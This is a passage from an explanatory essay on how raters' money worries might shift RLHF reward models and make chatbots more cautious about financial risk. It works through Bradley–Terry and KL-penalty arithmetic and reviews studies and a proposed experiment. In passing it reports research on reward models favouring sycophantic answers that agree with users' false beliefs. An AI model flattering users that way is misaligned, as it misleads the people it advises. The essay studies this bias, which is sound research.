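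They also compare an all-or-nothing bonus with pay that rises steadily with measured quality. Both leave the company worse off than if it could observe quality directly, but the shortfall shrinks as it checks more labels. Quadrupling the checks cuts the shortfall to about a quarter of its original size with steadily rising pay, but only to a little under half with the all-or-nothing bonus. Steadily rising pay would also prevent any single rejection from sharply reducing a rater's pay.

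In their model, however, raters decide how much effort to make, and their labels become more random when they make less. They never choose a label because they expect a reviewer to like it, so the model does not predict that insecure raters will play it safe.

No known study has tested whether real raters do so, and the public datasets are poorly suited to testing it. PRISM paid £9 an hour whichever answers people preferred, so its raters had no reviewer to please. PRISM does warn that people who take part for money may not report their preferences honestly, but it does not measure this. The quality checks in DICES looked for raters who gave every conversation the same label, so they might have removed someone who dealt with uncertainty by always choosing the same safe option.

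Commercial work creates stronger incentives, but few of the American data workers in the 2025 survey knew exactly what standards they had to meet. Raters who can't tell what a reviewer wants may choose the answer that looks most careful, or stop guessing and say what they think.

A rater may choose a cautious answer because they expect the reviewer to approve it or because they fear for the user's savings. If the company began to reward bold answers, a rater who had been guessing the reviewer's choice would switch to them sooner than one who was worried about the user. Researchers could also ask raters which answer they prefer and which they expect the reviewer to prefer, much as Rastogi and colleagues asked about personal and general harm. If insecure raters' labels matched the choice they expected from the reviewer more often than secure raters' labels did, fear of losing work would be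 the likelier explanation. A company could then reduce the effect by letting raters contest rejections, without changing anyone's attitude to risk.

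## The mathematics: when a shift among raters becomes a shift in the model

Suppose money worries make some raters choose warnings more often, whether from caution or from fear of a reviewer. The effect on a model depends on two calculations, one that turns labels into rewards and one that turns rewards into a new mix of answers.

### From labels to rewards

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that a rater is more likely to choose an answer the further its reward exceeds the other answer's. If d is the reward for the bakery warning minus the reward for the encouragement, the probability that a rater chooses the warning is

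P = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

where e is about 2.718. With equal rewards, raters choose the warning half the time. A difference of 1 raises the figure to 73%, and a difference of 2 raises it to 88%.

Training fits rewards to the raters' labels. If raters choose the warning with probability P, the fitted reward difference is the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(P / (1 − P)).

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use this formula to calculate how a shift among raters changes the reward model. Let f be the fraction of labels that raters give in an altered state, and δ the change in their probability of choosing one of the answers. The average probability then changes by f × δ. If a fifth of the labels come from raters in that state and δ is 15 percentage points, the average rises by 3 points. Where raters would otherwise split evenly, it rises from 0.50 to 0.53, and the reward difference rises from zero to ln(0.53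 / 0.47), or about 0.12.

These values are illustrative, because Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have not measured f or δ for income or for emotional strain, which is their main concern. The calculation also assumes that the reward model fits this pair exactly, but a real one has to fit many pairs at once and won't fit all of them exactly.

The same three-point shift changes the reward difference more when raters nearly agree. Moving from 90% to 93% raises the odds from 9 to 1 to more than 13 to 1. This adds 0.39 to the reward difference, over three times as much as in the even split.

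This matters when a reward model learns from many pairs. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses a similar bias, raters' preference for answers that agree with the user. Applied to caution, its result is that only comparisons between a cautious answer and a bold one can make the reward model favour caution, and that the average log odds across those pairs determine whether it favours caution or boldness. Suppose raters choose the cautious answer 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 2% of the time in the tenth, where caution is absurd. They choose the cautious answer in 54% of all comparisons, yet the average log odds of choosing it are just below zero. If one set of rewards can explain all these choices, the bold answers get the higher reward on average.

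### From rewards to answers

The last stage of RLHF uses a KL penalty to discourage the model from moving far from its starting point. The penalty is named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The penalty's strength is λ (lambda), and a larger λ keeps the model closer to its starting point.

In the model that best balances reward against penalty, the new probability of each answer is exactly proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(reward/λ). A change of 0.12 in the reward difference therefore multiplies the odds of a warning by e^(0.12/λ). The table shows the effect on a model that would otherwise have given the warning and the encouragement equally often.

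| λ | Odds of a warning multiply by | Share of answers that warn |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.13 | 53% |
| 0.5 | 1.27 | 56% |
| 0.1 | 3.3 | 77% |
| 0.05 | 11 | 92% |

At λ = 1, the model's answers split the same way as the raters'. At λ = 0.1, the formula raises the odds among raters to the tenth power, so a 53% majority becomes 77% of the model's answers. This would happen to any majority view, whatever its cause. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) proves that when groups of raters disagree, standard RLHF and DPO can amplify the majority's preference by several orders of magnitude, and traces the problem to the KL penalty.

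These figures describe an optimum that real training only approximates. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that the actual change depends on the model's capacity, the training procedure and how reward varies across all the answers the model could give, not just two of them.

The size of the shift also depends on how often the model would otherwise warn. With λ = 0.1, a warning rate of 1% would rise to about 3%, while a rate of 99% would barely change. Raters' finances should therefore have the most influence on questions like the bakery one, where neither answer is much more likely than the other.

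Shapira and colleagues extend the analysis to every answer the model might give. A behaviour becomes more common if answers that show it tend to earn more reward than the others, with extra weight on the highest scores. Suppose raters like warnings but dislike long answers, and the model's answers with warnings are usually long. The two preferences could cancel, so training would not make warnings more common. Under strong optimisation, rare answers with exceptionally high scores can even reverse the direction of the change.

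Shapira and colleagues tested part of this on questions in which the user had stated a false belief. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with public reward models. Agreement had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. On those questions, picking the highest-scoring of several answers increased agreement, and on the rest it reduced agreement. This is good evidence that a difference in average reward predicts the direction of a change in behaviour. It does not show which raters caused the difference, and nobody has repeated the test for financial caution.

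### When shifts cancel

Independent deviations that average to zero fade as labels accumulate. Lasting shifts can also cancel if groups of raters move in opposite directions, because the overall shift is the sum of f × δ across groups.

Suppose 40% of the labels on the bakery question come from poor raters, and that hardship has made some of them more cautious and others bolder, as seemed to happen with people's own gambles in the French and British panel. Without hardship, every rater would have chosen the warning half the time.

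| Raters | Share of labels | Probability of choosing the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Not poor | 60% | 50% |
| Poor and more cautious | 25% | 70% |
| Poor and bolder | 15% | 20% |
| All raters | 100% | 50.5% |

The cautious raters raise the average by 5 points and the bold ones lower it by 4.5, so it rises by only half a point. Disagreement grows much more, with the standard deviation of the raters' probabilities rising from zero to 15 points.

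The ideal model would warn 55% of the time at λ = 0.1, compared with 88% if the bold raters had stayed at 50%. Cancellation removes most of the effect, but a shift of half a percentage point among raters still becomes a shift of five points in the model. In the panel, extreme caution was more common than extreme boldness, so if labels followed the same pattern, cancellation would probably be incomplete.

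A company could easily miss the disagreement. If it asks two different raters about the same pair, they will agree about half the time, as they would if nobody's finances had any effect. The difference appears only when the same person labels several similar pairs, where two labels from one rater would match 55% of the time instead of 50%.

Opposite shifts cancel only if they concern the same kind of question, because a reward model's score depends on the question as well as the answer. If poor raters were three points more cautious about savings and three points bolder about holidays, their average shift would be zero, but the model could learn both tendencies.

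The averaging also leaves out how strongly people feel. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies "hidden context", meaning anything that affects labels but is not given to the reward model. In its opening example, the hidden context is income. A company trains a college admissions chatbot on the preferences of its users, most of whom are well off. These well-off users prefer answers that omit the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less.

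Suppose 80% of users are well off and lose 1 point of benefit from reading about the grant, while the other 20% gain 10 points. Mentioning the grant brings an average benefit of 1.2 points, but only 20% of labels favour mentioning it. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the reward model ranks answers by their Borda count, which is the average probability that an answer beats another. Each label counts once, however much the answer matters to the rater. A few poor raters who feel strongly about warnings may therefore influence a model less than a large group with a slight preference.

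When raters' deviations are independent, average zero and have the same distribution for every answer, the reward model still ranks answers by their average benefit. The ranking can be wrong when raters disagree more about some answers than others.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also found a way to detect such divisions without knowing who the raters are. An answer that half of them love and half hate will win about half its comparisons, even against mediocre answers. A single score can't represent that split, so their method gives each answer a range of scores. They tried it on data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The question and answer explained 89% of the variation in scores when the method used only the helpfulness labels, 77% when it used only the harmlessness labels, and 53% when it used both. A company could use the method to find questions that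 divide its raters, but it would need facts about the raters to learn whether money was the reason.

### Raters who share a vendor

Raters who work for the same vendor share deadlines, instructions and bad news, so their labels may be more alike than those of people chosen at random. The intraclass correlation, ρ (rho), measures this likeness. It is 0 if members of a group are no more alike than strangers and 1 if they are identical. For groups of n people, the design effect is

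D = 1 + (n − 1)ρ

and dividing the number of raters by D gives the number of independent raters who would provide as much information. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk take 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with ρ = 0.1. D is then 20.9, so the 1,000 raters are worth about 48 independent ones. Nobody has measured ρ for preference raters, so this value is illustrative too.

With clustering, the mean shift is still f × δ, but it is harder to detect. If each rater labels one pair and opinion is evenly divided, the typical chance error in the average is 1.6 percentage points for 1,000 independent raters and about 7 points for the clustered ones. A researcher could easily overlook a 3-point shift that the model then learns.

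Those chance errors also enter the training data. If a company buys all its labels from one vendor in one bad quarter, its data will carry that quarter's full shift, much as a rush batch ordered just before payday would. Clustering labels this way can keep a temporary shift from averaging out, though it does not create a lasting one.

Hiring more people from the same group soon adds little. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) gives a formula for the number of judgments needed from a single group. With ρ = 0.1, it takes 9 raters from that group to match five independent ones and 81 to match nine, and no number of them can match ten.

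Collecting more ratings from the same few people has a similar limit. In *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026), three people rated emojis that language models had chosen to go with sentences. Differences between the raters explained far more of the variation in scores than differences between the models did, and leaving out one rater could change which model ranked first. Meeting a conventional standard of reliability would have required 27 raters, and with three, even 500,000 sentences would not have been enough.

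AI labellers can be even more repetitive. In tests for *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings of the same item by one AI model gave as much information as between one and two independent ratings. If an AI labeller has learned to favour warnings, asking it again will mostly repeat that preference.

### Belief, dislike of risk or instructions

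A three-point shift affects the reward model in the same way whatever its cause, but the cause determines whether the model has learned a risk attitude or something else.

Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, separate belief from preference with the example of an emergency doctor. The doctor treats a patient for a heart attack once its probability passes a threshold, which depends on how bad the doctor thinks an unnecessary treatment is compared with a missed heart attack. Someone who sees only the treatment cannot tell whether the doctor thought a heart attack likely or had a low threshold.

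The bakery example shows the same problem with three imaginary raters. Amir thinks the business has a 60% chance of failing, and would choose the warning at any chance above 50%. Beth puts the chance at 30%, but would choose the warning above 20%. Carl also puts it at 30% and has the same 50% threshold as Amir, but the guidelines tell him to favour warnings whenever savings are at stake. All three choose the warning, although only Beth is unusually wary of risk.

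If the question gave a reliable 40% chance of failure, Amir would switch to the encouraging answer, while Beth and Carl would not. Changing Carl's guidelines would then distinguish him from Beth. Laidlaw and Russell prove that decisions reveal a person's threshold only if the right decision is uncertain. For example, nobody would quarantine a traveller after a perfectly accurate negative test, so not quarantining them doesn't show how anyone weighs freedom against public health.

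Beliefs can change preference labels in practice. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025), Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues showed some people a video of a self-driving car behaving well and others a video of it drifting across lanes and crashing. Everyone then compared pairs of clips of legal driving, one faster and one safer. People who had seen the crash favoured the safer clips more than the others did (p = 0.015).

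The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from people who had seen no video. The analysis covered 138 people and used only the answers they were extremely confident in. The crash may also have made people more anxious about driving in general, although their written comments suggest that it lowered their opinion of this car's abilities. A rater who has watched relatives' shops close might likewise choose the bakery warning because failure seems likely to them, even if they don't especially dislike risk.

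A system that ignores a person's beliefs can learn the wrong goal. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, describe a person who wants a robot to reach treasure on a grid quickly. The person wrongly believes that a robot leaving the left edge will reappear on the right, next to the treasure, and so prefers a move to the left. A system that assumes the person's beliefs are correct may infer that something on the left is valuable. Marklund and Van Roy propose learning what the person values separately from what they expect to happen next. An ordinary reward model gives each answer only one score, which combines the two.

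Most comparisons of finished answers don't state probabilities, which makes risk attitude still harder to infer. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out what different kinds of choices can reveal. If people never made mistakes, comparisons of definite outcomes would reveal only the order of their preferences. Nearly everyone prefers £800 to £400 and £400 to nothing, so those choices can't distinguish a cautious person from a bold one. Choices between gambles reveal more, because they show how much extra money makes up for a greater chance of getting nothing.

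Raters' mistakes add some information about the size of their preferences if they follow the Bradley–Terry pattern. Suppose raters choose £400 over nothing 95% of the time, but £800 over £400 only 75% of the time. The fitted reward rises by 2.9 for the first £400 and by 1.1 for the second. A system that maximised this reward would take a sure £400 over a 50% chance of £800. It would have learned risk aversion from the pattern of raters' errors, even though no rater had judged a gamble. But Skalse and colleagues warn that many other kinds of error do not reveal the size of a preference in this way, so the risk attitude the system learned could be wrong.

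Differences in raters' attention can look like differences in their preferences. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) models the log odds of a choice as a default tendency plus the product of the rater's attention and the real difference in quality. An even split can therefore mean that two answers are equally good, or that one is much better and raters didn't notice. Xing proves that labels alone cannot separate quality, attention and defaults. If rushed raters tend to pick whichever answer looks more careful, the reward model will learn that habit as a preference for caution.

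How long raters take could help interpret evenly divided choices. Xing analysed an experiment in which 25 people judged which of two bars was closer to a target angle. They took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was greatest. An even split may therefore mean something different when raters choose slowly than when they choose quickly. But judging bars is much simpler than judging business advice, and a slow rater may just be reading a long answer.

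Because of how companies construct comparisons, raters' choices may reveal nothing about their attitudes to risk. Schweizer and Geyer-Schulz (2023), in *Evaluating the Risk Alignment of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tested a well-known method of learning from preferences in simple grid worlds. They warn that the preference data may contain no information about risk because of how the queries are built, and that the learning algorithm doesn't explicitly account for risk either. A model trained on such data could still become more or less cautious, but its caution would not show how cautious the raters are.

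Even choices between explicit gambles depend on a person's circumstances as well as their tastes. *Outside options and risk attitude* (2025) studies people who have something to fall back on. A fallback makes them look bolder than they are, so from their choices we can infer only a minimum for their risk aversion, and nothing about the fallback. A rater with well-off parents might encourage the baker because they imagine that everyone has such parents, rather than because they enjoy taking risks.

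## Training experiments and tests of released models

Training experiments show that preference labels can give a model a definite attitude to risk, at least when every label comes from a chooser with that attitude. No known experiment has compared models trained on labels from richer and poorer raters. The closest one compared labels from men and women, liberals and conservatives, and white and Black raters, and the resulting models differed slightly. Other experiments made models much more cautious without varying the raters, so a cautious model is weak evidence that its raters were cautious.

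### Artificial raters

Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, used formulas in place of human raters. They generated thousands of pairs of gambles, such as a 60% chance of $500 and a 40% chance of $200 versus a 30% chance of $1,000 and a 70% chance of $50. Each formula calculated how much a person with a particular attitude to risk would value each gamble. The researchers then used the Bradley–Terry model to generate preference labels from these values. The labels usually favored the gamble with the higher value, but did so less often when the two values were close.

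The researchers used DPO to train six small models on labels from each of six formulas, then tested them on new pairs. The table covers three of the formulas. The certainty equivalents are for an even chance of $100 or $400, which pays $250 on average.

| Artificial rater | Certainty equivalent | Trained models' agreement with its choices | Highest possible agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderately cautious | $200 | 85–92% | 94% |
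| Slightly cautious | $214 | 86–94% | 97% |
| Bold | $356 | 94–98% | 99.9% |

Agreement ranged from 84.6% to 98.3% across the six formulas, and it cannot reach 100% because the formulas' choices are partly random. These figures probably overstate how well the models learned each attitude, since cautious and bold choosers often agree when one gamble pays far more on average.

Wang and colleagues also tried supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to copy the preferred answer without comparing it with the rejected one. DPO came closer than supervised fine-tuning to the artificial raters' choices in 32 of 36 comparisons. Putting up to 40 example choices in the prompt, with no training, did not improve the models' predictions. DPO, which companies use on real raters' labels, was therefore the best of the three methods at picking up an attitude to risk.

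To test whether the attitude carried over to other subjects, the researchers gave one model and three trained versions of it a questionnaire about risks in five areas of life. Questions included how likely they were to invest 10% of their annual income in a new business or to ride a motorcycle without a helmet. The version trained on the bold rater's labels scored highest on financial risk-taking, but the versions differed much less on health, ethics, leisure and social life. If real labels work the same way, raters who prefer warnings about bakeries might make a model more cautious about shares but hardly change its medical advice.

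The bold version also rated the activities as less risky than the other versions did. This is odd because the artificial raters differed only in their taste for risk. Every gamble came with exact probabilities, so the raters could not differ in optimism. The model seems to have turned a difference in taste into a difference in belief. A chatbot that learned boldness from its raters might therefore tell a user that bakeries seldom fail, which is worse than encouraging the user while giving the true odds.

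Training had a modest effect on scores on a standard 13-question test for investors, where 18 points or fewer counts as low risk tolerance and 33 or more as high. Each of the six models scored between 3.6 and 5.7 points higher when trained on the bold rater's labels than when trained on the moderately cautious rater's. Instructions had a much larger effect. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, averaged 42 when told to play an aggressive investor and 15 when told to play a cautious one. A sentence about caution in a chatbot's hidden instructions could therefore outweigh what the model learned from raters.

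These experiments also used far more extreme labels than raters' finances are likely to produce. All the labels in a training set came from one chooser with one risk attitude, whereas the earlier calculations considered a shift of three percentage points in a mixed workforce. Wang and colleagues did not mix labels from different artificial raters, so their results do not show how small a shift a model would learn. Their gambles also included every probability, which finished answers about a bakery rarely do.

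Buchanan and Foster used a more direct method to give an open model preset attitudes to risk. They scored each investment by its average return minus β (beta) times its average squared return, so a higher β means more caution. Suppose one investment returns 5% on average with a standard deviation of 10%, and another returns 12% with a standard deviation of 20%. With returns written as fractions, a chooser prefers the second investment if β is below about 1.7 and the first if β is higher. The researchers trained the model towards chosen values of β, and its choices matched them closely. They note that this differs from RLHF and DPO because the model learned a formula rather than learning from human comparisons. A company could use the same method to set its model's caution after the raters had finished.

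A model's attitude to losses may be separate from its attitude to uncertain gains. In *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs*, Liu (2025) found that using DPO to make models follow the risk preferences of particular personas made the models treat losses more rationally. The bakery user could lose £20,000, so labels that change how a model weighs losses might affect its advice even if its attitude to lottery prizes stayed the same.

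### Different groups of human raters

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested whether it matters who the raters are. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person read five answers to questions about gender and rated each answer on five qualities, producing 27,375 ratings. The answers came from a model without safety filters, which the researchers sometimes told to reply as an empathetic person or as a believer in patriarchy.

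Men had 18% lower odds than women of giving an answer a higher toxicity rating, where toxicity meant rudeness, threats or attacks on a group. Conservatives had 27% higher odds than liberals of rating an answer as more emotionally aware, and Black participants had 44% higher odds than white participants of doing so.

The researchers then used DPO to train separate copies of seven small models on each group's ratings. Each comparison used equal numbers of ratings from the two groups. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini scored the trained models' answers.

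| Raters compared | Quality scored | Average difference between the trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal and conservative | Emotional awareness | 5.0 points higher with liberal raters |
| White and Black | Emotional awareness | 4.7 points higher with white raters |
| Female and male | Toxicity | 3.4 points lower with female raters |

The differences are in percentage points and were limited to the quality the raters had judged. For example, training on women's toxicity ratings instead of men's had no significant effect on emotional awareness. This agrees with the results from artificial raters, where training about money had little effect on other subjects.

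Conservative and Black raters saw more emotional awareness in the answers, yet GPT-4o-mini, the judge, gave the models trained on their ratings lower scores for it. These more generous raters may have approved of answers that GPT-4o-mini would mark down, which would teach their models to write more of them. In that case, the scores depend on the judge's standards as well as the raters'. If GPT-4o-mini's scoring of emotional awareness were closer to that of white liberals, it would give higher scores to models trained on their ratings, even if Black raters would have preferred the other models. Ali and colleagues compared the judge with two human experts on 50 answers and found 85% agreement, but that check could not detect a bias that the experts shared.

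The gaps may not come from differences between the groups. Any two sets of raters will produce slightly different models, because people vary and because they happen to read different answers. Opinions also varied a great deal within each group. Agreement on toxicity ratings was between 0.33 and 0.44 within the groups, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

To test whether luck could explain a gap of 3.5 points, researchers could divide the raters at random, ignoring gender, politics and ethnicity, train a model on each half and record the difference, then repeat this many times. If random halves typically differed by 2 points in either direction, luck would produce a gap that large about one time in 12. If they typically differed by 1 point, it almost never would. Ali and colleagues report no such comparison.

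The study does report that the differences were consistent across seven models and statistically significant, with p-values between 0.001 and 0.010. That rules out a quirk of one model, but all seven learned from the same two sets of ratings, so a quirk in those sets could still explain the differences. The comparison of white and Black raters is the most vulnerable to this problem. The study's 138 Black participants each gave five toxicity ratings and five emotional-awareness ratings, for a total of 690 ratings of each quality, spread over a pool of 1,761 answers. An equally small set of ratings from white participants would have covered mostly different answers, so some of the 4.7-point gap could reflect which answers each group read.

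Even if random splits confirmed the gaps, the data could not show whether money contributes to them, because Ali and colleagues asked about age, gender, ethnicity, politics and country, but not income. Money might contribute, since average incomes differ between some of these groups. The raters also had little reason to worry about a reviewer or a future contract, because they were filling in a single survey that took about ten minutes. None of them judged advice about savings or any other financial risk.

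The study does show that how ratings are handled can matter more than who gives them. Training on every individual toxicity rating reduced the models' toxicity by 24.2 points, while training on the majority verdict for each answer reduced it by 15.8. This 8.4-point gap is larger than any gap between groups. Some of it may come from the amount of data, since a majority vote turns several ratings into one.

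Majority voting could increase or reduce the influence of financially worried raters. Suppose three raters judge each pair of bakery answers. If each has a 20% chance of preferring the warning, the majority will prefer it only about 10% of the time, so voting halves the influence of a cautious minority. But if worry raises each rater's chance from 50% to 53%, the majority will prefer the warning 54.5% of the time, so voting turns a 3-point shift into a 4.5-point shift before training begins.

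### Caution without a change of raters

A model can become cautious even if its raters' finances stay the same. In *AI as Decision-Maker*, Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025) trained five models to be harmless, helpful and honest. They used supervised fine-tuning on a fixed, public set of 178 examples, with no reward model and no new raters. Each example has a good and a bad reply to a user. In one, the good reply is a refusal to explain how to make a bomb.

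The clearest results came from Mistral-7B, a small model with few built-in safeguards. The table compares the original model with the version trained on all 178 examples.

| Task | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness to take risks, from 0 to 10 | 6.28 | 4.05 |
| Amount invested out of $10 | $5.65 | $1.05 |
| Amount invested out of $100 | $58.75 | $0 |
| Choice among six gambles, from 1 (safest) to 6 (riskiest) | 4.05 | 2 |
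| Share put into a stock market fund, from 0 to 10 | 5.84 | 3.49 |

In the second and third tasks, each dollar invested had a 67% chance of being lost and a 33% chance of winning $2.50. The average gain was about 15 cents per dollar, so a risk-neutral investor would invest everything. The trained model invested very little, which limited its risk but gave up nearly all of that gain.

Ouyang and colleagues also trained separate versions of Mistral on only the harmlessness, helpfulness or honesty examples. When asked which type they were, all of them called themselves risk-averse every time. Some of the harmlessness examples contain the word "risk", but the helpfulness and honesty examples do not, so the models were not just copying the word.

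This experiment did not vary the raters' income, savings or job security. If ordinary safety training has the same effect, companies with wealthy raters and companies with poor ones could both end up with cautious models. Raters' finances could still add to that caution or reduce it, but researchers cannot assume that a cautious model got its caution from cautious people.

Across the five models, Ouyang and colleagues estimate that a 10% rise in a model's score on ethical questions reduces its risk-taking by 2% to 8%. Mistral had the largest gain in ethics and one of the largest falls in risk-taking, while GPT-4o, which already answered more than 90% of the ethical questions correctly, barely changed on either measure. The size of the effect on other models is uncertain. The calculation uses 500 answers from each model but compares only five changes in ethics scores, and more answers per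 model would not make up for having so few models.

It is also unclear whether the trained Mistral had learned risk aversion itself. The researchers told the models to seek risk, be neutral about it or avoid it, then asked how much they would invest in the stock market fund.

| Instruction | Original Mistral | Trained Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Love risk | 7.23 | 3.92 |
| Be neutral about risk | 4.32 | 3.43 |
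| Avoid risk | 3.56 | 3.61 |

Ouyang and colleagues conclude that the training created a lasting bias towards caution. But the trained model gave nearly the same answer whatever attitude to risk they told it to take, and it invested slightly more when told to avoid risk than when told to be neutral. When told to avoid risk, it was no more cautious than the original model. An equally good explanation is that training on 178 examples made a small model worse at following instructions about risk.

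The trained model's forecasts raise the same doubt. Ouyang and colleagues had the models predict, from transcripts of companies' calls with investors, whether each company would cut or increase its capital spending, on a scale from −1 to 1. The original Mistral's average prediction was 0.124, and the trained version's was 0.001. The researchers interpret this as excessive caution, but pessimistic forecasts would have been negative. A score of zero meant either "no change" or "no information is provided", so the trained model may often have avoided making a prediction. That would be the second kind of caution described at the start, hedging and refusing, more than a preference for safe gambles.

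Companies' own training seems to have a milder effect. Wang and colleagues tested two models before and after their developers trained them to follow instructions. On the 13-question investor test, the finished version of Meta's Llama scored 2.1 points lower than the raw one, and Alibaba's Qwen scored 4.2 points lower. Both became more cautious, as Ouyang and colleagues would predict. But the finished versions responded more strongly than the raw ones when told to play an aggressive investor, so thorough commercial training does not seem to keep a model cautious regardless of instructions, as the 178 examples may have done to Mistral.

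### What released models can reveal

Comparing a developer's raw and finished models keeps the underlying model the same, whereas models from different companies differ in almost everything. Buchanan and Foster tested models available in June 2026 and found that risk aversion differed between the major laboratories' models, enough to change which investments a model would choose. Poorer raters at one laboratory could explain such a difference, but so could different training text, written principles, rater instructions or AI labels. Laboratories can even share raters, through vendors such as Mercor.

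In *AI as Decision-Maker*, Ouyang and colleagues asked an older and larger sample of 50 models to rate their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10. Average ratings ranged from 0 to 8.11, and models from the same family could differ strongly. More cautious models tended to rank higher for safety, but the safety ranking accounted for only about 9% of the variation in risk-taking on that question.

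OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo was both safer and more risk-averse than the earlier GPT-3.5. Ouyang and colleagues see this as further evidence that ethical training produces caution. Another possible explanation is that OpenAI changed its raters between the two models. There is no public record of who rated which model, so both explanations fit the scores equally well.

In the stock market task, the models' ranking with $100 to invest accounted for 95% of the variation in their ranking with $10,000. Buchanan and Foster found that models ranked investments consistently, but that the strength of a preference could change when an option moved from first to second place or a clearly worse third option was added. A model nearly indifferent between two options might therefore choose differently depending on the order or number of options. Buchanan and Foster also made each model answer with a single letter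 and no reasoning, which is unlike the way a chatbot advises a user.

A single number for a model's risk aversion can also mislead, because for some models it would describe very little of what they do. Wang and colleagues fitted a range of standard economic formulas to the choices of six models. The best formula for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct predicted 94% of its choices, but the best for a small version of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, predicted only 60%, little better than a coin toss. Reasoning models sometimes gave separate recommendations for different scenarios or never reached an answer.

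A model can also give a cautious answer for reasons unlike a person's. *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 models on the St Petersburg game. In a common version, the player tosses a coin until it lands heads and receives $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third and so on. Each possible toss adds $1 to the average payoff, because the prize doubles as its probability halves. The number of tosses has no limit, so the average payoff is infinite, yet most people would pay only a small sum to play.

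Huang and colleagues also changed the game's length, the number of times the player could play and how much money the player had. They warn that models can look cautious without deciding as people do. The game is a famous puzzle, so a model may offer a small sum because it has read that people do. In that case, the small offer would not be evidence of risk aversion or of the raters' influence.

Reward models learn from raters' labels more directly than finished chatbots do. An auditor could have a public reward model score possible answers to survey questions, then check whether it gives higher scores to the answers chosen by richer or poorer respondents. Suppose its highest-scoring answers about financial risk matched those of poorer respondents 62% of the time and those of richer ones 58% of the time. Poorer raters could have caused that gap, but so could instructions to favour warnings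 about savings. A reward model also usually starts as a language model, so the gap may reflect opinions it learned before training on the labels. To separate these causes, the auditor would need to compare reward models built from the same starting model and trained on labels from different raters who followed the same instructions.

Researchers can also test whether giving a model a persona changes its choices. Some of Wang and colleagues' cautious prompts described financial circumstances, such as those of a retiree on a fixed income or a parent saving for a child's college fees. All six models chose more safely with the cautious prompts than with neutral ones. But the prompts also stated that the retiree could not afford any losses and that the college money had to be there in 15 years. The models may have been following those instructions, without drawing on anything they had learned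 about how people on low or fixed incomes behave.

A cleaner test would change only the persona's income. A model that became more cautious for a poorer persona might still be giving sensible advice, because losing £20,000 does more harm to someone with no other savings. Liu found that models made reasonable choices for personas in simple situations but did worse on more complex economic tasks, so the results could also depend on how much detail the test included.

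Persona tests also vary the income of the user or of the character the model plays, while the raters who trained the model stay the same. A model could learn from books and websites that poor people should avoid risk, even if all its raters were rich. Conversely, financially worried raters might make a model warn everyone equally about risks such as opening a bakery, and a test comparing rich and poor personas would then find no difference.

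## How data could test the question

Existing datasets can't settle the question, so testing it would take new data. Nobody has carried out the study proposed below. A university could do most of it with paid raters, but only an AI company could test the result inside its own training process.

The study would compare how often financially secure and insecure raters choose the more cautious of two answers, keeping the answers, guidelines, language and country the same. If insecure raters chose the cautious answer 53% of the time and secure raters 50%, the shift would be three percentage points.

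### Pairs that differ only in caution

Two ordinary chatbot answers differ in length, tone and accuracy as well as caution, so researchers would write pairs that differ only in caution. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) also varies one thing at a time to test a reward model. The model scored the same answers to two versions of a question that differed only in the race or gender of the person mentioned. Scores were higher on average when that person was white or male, and because the answers were identical, they could not explain the gap.

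| What the pair tests | The user's situation | One answer | The other answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial risk | Has £20,000; a bakery has a 40% chance of losing it all and a 60% chance of turning it into £45,000 | Keep the savings | Open the bakery |
| Patience | Can have £1,000 now or £1,150 in a year, both guaranteed | Wait | Take the money now |
| Refusal | Wants to replace a light switch at home | Declines to help | Explains how to do it safely |
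| Hedging | Faces the same bakery odds | "It might perhaps be worth opening" | "It is worth opening" |

At the odds in the table, the bakery is worth £27,000 on average. It would be worth less than the £20,000 only if the chance of failure were above about 56%. Researchers could vary the odds from pair to pair to find the point at which each group of raters switches to the cautious answer.

Researchers would analyse the four kinds of pair separately, because an impatient rater is not necessarily cautious. The light-switch question would also need a third answer that recommends an electrician. Without it, researchers could not tell whether raters disliked danger or liked refusals.

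Raters would estimate how many of 100 users who followed each answer would end up worse off, and how badly. They would do this on a different day, since asking on the same day might make them think harder about the odds than usual. If insecure raters expected 55 bakeries in 100 to fail despite the stated 40%, their warnings could come from doubting that figure. Researchers would then compare secure and insecure raters who expected the same number of failures. If the gap between the two groups disappeared, that would suggest their beliefs explained it, but if it remained, it could reflect a difference in risk attitude.

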